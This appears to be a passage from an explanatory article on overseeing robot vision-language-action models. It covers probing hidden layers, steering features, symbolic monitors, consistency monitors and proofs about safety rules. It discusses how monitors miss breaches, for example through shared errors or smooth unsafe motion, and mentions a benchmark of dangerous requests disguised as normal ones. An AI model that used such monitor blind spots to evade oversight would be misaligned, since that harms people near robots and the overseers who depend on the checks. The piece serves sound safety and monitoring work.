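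Averaged over both settings, the two methods solved about the same share of tasks (22% and 25%). The main tests used VLMs that anyone can download, with at most 78 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 showed the same reversal between settings. Current models would probably score higher with both methods, but the reason for the reversal doesn't depend on a particular model.

### Reading symbolic states from hidden layers

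An engineer can look for atoms inside a VLA with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict an atom from the network's internal activity. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, did this with OpenVLA, an older VLA with 7 billion parameters. The activity in each of its 33 hidden layers is a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The probe computes

ŷ = σ(Wh + b),

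where W and b are fitted numbers and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Each entry of ŷ is a score for one atom, such as on(bowl-1, plate-1) or grasped(bowl-1).

The researchers recorded 50 successful runs of ten simulated tasks, all involving picking up a black bowl and putting it on a plate. Programs with access to the simulator supplied the true atoms. In most layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate for every kind of predicate, and only those in the first layer were much less accurate. The researchers had expected object relations to appear in earlier layers than facts about the robot's actions, but found no such pattern.

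The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers removed atoms that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but a probe that always answered "false" would still be 98% accurate on an atom that was true in 2% of frames. Apart from the two bowls, every object also started in the same place in every task, so a probe could do well by learning the usual course of a run. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of variety made probing much easier.

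A more important limitation for oversight is that all the runs were successful. A monitor has to work when the bowl slips out of the gripper, and none of the runs included such a case. The probes might report the bowl as grasped because it normally is at that point in the movement.

Lu and colleagues also connected the probes to DIARC, a *cognitive architecture*, or system that combines symbolic reasoning with robot control. DIARC stores the atoms as beliefs, so it can detect contradictions, such as the bowl being both on the plate and in the drawer. An operator can watch the atoms change and later scroll back through the run. The connection turns each score into a 0 or 1, which discards the information needed to compute a conflict mass. DIARC doesn't yet intervene when it finds a contradiction.

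The experiment shows that the network contains information about the atoms, but not that it uses this information to choose actions. A layer could accurately encode grasped(bowl-1) without later layers using it. The probe would then be correct about the scene, even though the information it read had no effect on the robot's decision.

### Steering internal features

To find out whether the network uses a feature, an engineer can change it and watch the robot. Suppose w is the row of W that belongs to grasped(bowl-1). Adding

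δw/‖w‖²

to h raises the log-odds of that atom by δ. To move the probe's score from 0.1 to 0.9, δ has to be about 4.4. If the arm then stops reaching for the bowl and heads for the plate, the altered activity affects the action in the way the name suggests.

If the arm doesn't react, the probe may have found a direction that the rest of the network doesn't use. An odd movement is harder to interpret, because the change may have put the network in a state that never occurs in practice. The same direction may also affect other atoms, so the engineer should check the other probes after each change.

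Häon, Stocking and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could control aspects of a robot's movement, such as its speed, by steering features inside OpenVLA and an earlier π model. Because the intervention changed what the robot did, it is better evidence that the network uses a feature than a probe's accuracy is. But a feature for moving quickly represents a property of the action. A separate experiment would be needed to show that the network has a feature for holding(cup) and uses it before the robot moves to the sink.

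### Written reasoning before acting

Some VLAs produce readable text. Parada (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5 and a second model as a step towards robots with "advanced thinking". The announcement doesn't show that such text matches the computation that selects the movement.

π0.7 uses text in a more limited way. A high-level model turns "clean the kitchen" into a series of subtasks such as "open the fridge door", and each subtask becomes part of the VLA's prompt. A person can write the subtasks instead. By coaching the robot step by step, people got it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the researchers could then use the coaching to train the high-level model to give similar instructions itself.

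The coaching is evidence that the text influences the action. But the text gives the next step without the facts behind it. For example, "Put the cup in the sink" doesn't record whether the gripper is holding the cup. The training also removed each part of the prompt at random so that the VLA could work without it. The camera images always reach the network, so it could still bypass the text, as described earlier. Swapping commands in the same scene, as in the earlier test with the cup and the bowl, would show how much the action depends on the text.

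Subgoal images may be more useful for checking. An image model could score the predicates in the generated picture before the robot moves. If the picture shows a knife at the edge of the table, the system could reject that subgoal under a safety rule. The check would cover only what the picture shows, and the robot might still produce a different result.

Reasoning in text doesn't reliably improve decisions. Merler and colleagues had vision-language models (VLMs) write out their reasoning before answering. In household tasks, this cut the success rate of VLMs that wrote whole plans from 39% to 23%, and allowing longer text raised it only to 26%. In block tasks, the success rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%. The experiment did not test whether the written reasons matched the causes of the answers.

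### Four questions about a breach

Suppose a safety rule forbids the kitchen robot from moving a knife while a person is within reach. If the robot breaks this rule, how an engineer can respond depends on which of the two designs it uses.

| | Image models with a knowledge base | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be detected? | Yes, if the rule's concepts have accurate scores | Sometimes, if the robot moves erratically or makes no progress |
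| Can it be located? | To the atoms and rule involved | To training examples that influenced the behaviour, or to a suspect internal feature |
| Can it be corrected? | By changing a score, a rule or a grounding | By changing the prompt or the training data |
| Can it be proved absent? | For a plan, if its starting atoms and action model are right | Not for images of real scenes, though tests can limit its likely frequency |

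*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents two monitors that need no symbols. One compares successive action chunks, which overlap in time. If the policy keeps changing the actions it predicts for the same moment, the robot is probably failing. The other uses a VLM to judge whether the task is progressing. Neither needs examples of failures for training.

These monitors would miss some breaches that a safety rule could catch, such as a robot smoothly carrying a knife past a person's hand, because the robot is moving consistently and making progress. Judging progress is also difficult. According to Labellerr, DeepMind's ER 2 model was right 57.4% of the time when classifying how far a robot had got with an action. However, a consistency monitor can catch a jerky, failing grasp for which nobody has written a predicate.

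To locate the cause of a failure, Agia uses *influence functions*, which estimate how each training demonstration affected the policy's performance. An engineer might trace a failure to a few demonstrations in which people moved knives close to one another. Removing them and retraining could fix the behaviour. But the engineer has to work out what the demonstrations have in common, because the method gives a list of examples rather than a statement such as "the robot scored the person as out of reach". Retraining can also change behaviour in other situations, so the engineer would have to repeat the other tests.

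Correcting a symbolic rule is more precise than correcting an end-to-end model, but the correction can still be wrong. For example, an engineer who shortens the distance that counts as "within reach" to stop false alarms may also suppress correct ones.

Only the symbolic design allows a proof, and the proof covers only the symbolic model, not the accuracy of the image model. A planner can prove that no step in a plan moves a knife while person-within-reach is true. But if people come within reach 1,000 times a day and the image model misses 1% of them, the robot will fail to detect a person about ten times a day, and those people will be in danger even though the proof is valid.

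The engineer can test an end-to-end model. If 3,000 independent runs contain no breach, the true breach rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000 for conditions like those tested. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark, a test of this kind, contains hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Argon is not the VLA that moves the arm, so this result doesn't put an upper limit on how often the VLA moves unsafely.

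A formal proof about a VLA would be difficult both because of the network's size and because the property to be proved has to be defined over images. Proving that the VLA never moves a knife near a person, for example, requires defining which images contain a person within reach. Pixels don't supply that definition, so the proof would still need a grounding for the predicate "person within reach".

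### What the symbolic design costs

Structured reasoning requires someone to write and maintain descriptions of objects, skills and rules. Quartey (2026) writes in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that this engineering work has traditionally limited where robots can use such reasoning. More of it is needed whenever the setting changes. A robot that moves from a kitchen to a laundry needs new predicates for cloth, new actions and tests for both, whereas a VLA mainly needs new recordings.

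A missing concept is worse than a missing recording in that the log still looks complete. If the knowledge base has no predicate for wet floors, a dangerous plan can satisfy every rule. A VLA trained on many homes may slow down on a wet floor even though nobody listed the hazard, but it may also fail to, and there would be no log entry in either case.

Delay is a problem because the scene changes while a program reasons. *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot looking for a spare part on a ship. The reasoning program could send the robot towards the storage area and watch the camera data for the part, but by the time it had recognised the part and sent the command to stop, the robot would have moved on. At half a metre per second, a two-second delay would put the robot a metre past its target. The paper's system therefore sends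 a single "search" command and leaves recognition and stopping to a faster control layer. The drawback is that the reasoning program no longer supervises each moment of the search.

Errors also arise when symbolic instructions are turned into movements. A VLA told to "pick up the cup" may choose a different cup from the one called cup-1, or grasp the right cup so loosely that it slips. Merler and colleagues note that planning programs usually assume perfect execution, which is why the robot has to check each result. Each check requires another query to the image model, which can also return a wrong answer.

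End-to-end models also take a lot of effort, mostly before the robot is deployed. OpenVLA's training used nearly a million robot demonstrations. A small team can reuse a trained VLA without repeating that training, while rules written for one kitchen are less likely to suit another. For a narrow, stable task with a few serious hazards, writing the rules may still take less work than running enough tests to show that a VLA rarely breaks them.

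### Symbolic monitors over learned policies

A robot can use a VLA for movement and a knowledge base for supervision. The main choice is where the monitor gets its atoms.

In the system that Lu and colleagues built, the atoms come from a probe on the VLA itself. This is fast, because the network has already processed the image, and it may expose the policy's errors. But if glare hides the cup from the VLA, the probe may repeat the error, and the atoms will agree with the robot's mistaken behaviour. A separate image model with its own camera is more likely to detect that the cup is still on the table. An engineer could use both and compare their scores. If the separate model scores holding(cup) at 0.05 and the probe scores it at 0.95, the policy may be acting on a misperception.

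A monitor's value depends on how independent its errors are of the model's. Suppose a VLA starts a dangerous movement in 1 run out of 1,000, and the monitor misses 5% of dangerous movements. If the errors are independent, a dangerous movement goes undetected in 1 run out of 20,000. If the same glare causes both errors, the monitor may miss most of the dangerous movements the VLA starts, and the rate could stay close to 1 in 1,000.

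Quartey's thesis includes a design called PACTS, in which a learned skill outputs a movement and a prediction of its symbolic effects. For a grasp, the prediction would be that holding(cup) becomes true. A planner can use these predictions to order skills, track their progress and replan when something goes wrong. Producing both outputs with one network addresses the mismatch between an action model and a learned movement. However, one misreading of the scene can make both outputs wrong, so the robot still needs an observation from another source to confirm the effect.

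In HARMONIC, the architecture that Oruganti and colleagues use, a symbolic reasoner chooses the task and a separate control layer carries it out with a library of skills, which can include VLAs. Before each step, the reasoner compares what the plan requires with what it has recorded. In the ship example, details of the part are missing, so the reasoner asks the mechanic for them before it sends the robot to search.

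The researchers replaced this reasoner with each of six large language models. The models did not consistently check the information they had before acting, even when given the same procedures in plain English, and so made errors in diagnosis and in choosing actions. The comparison favours the symbolic reasoner, because the researchers judged the models against its behaviour in one maintenance scenario. It also didn't include VLAs, so it supports keeping explicit checks above the skill layer more than any claim about the skills themselves.

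A monitor also needs a safe way to intervene. Blocking a new action is fairly simple if the robot is standing still. But if a VLA is already pouring hot water, cutting off its commands could leave the jug tilted. The control layer therefore needs a tested response for each stage of a task, such as setting the jug upright before stopping, and must run faster than the reasoner that triggers the response.
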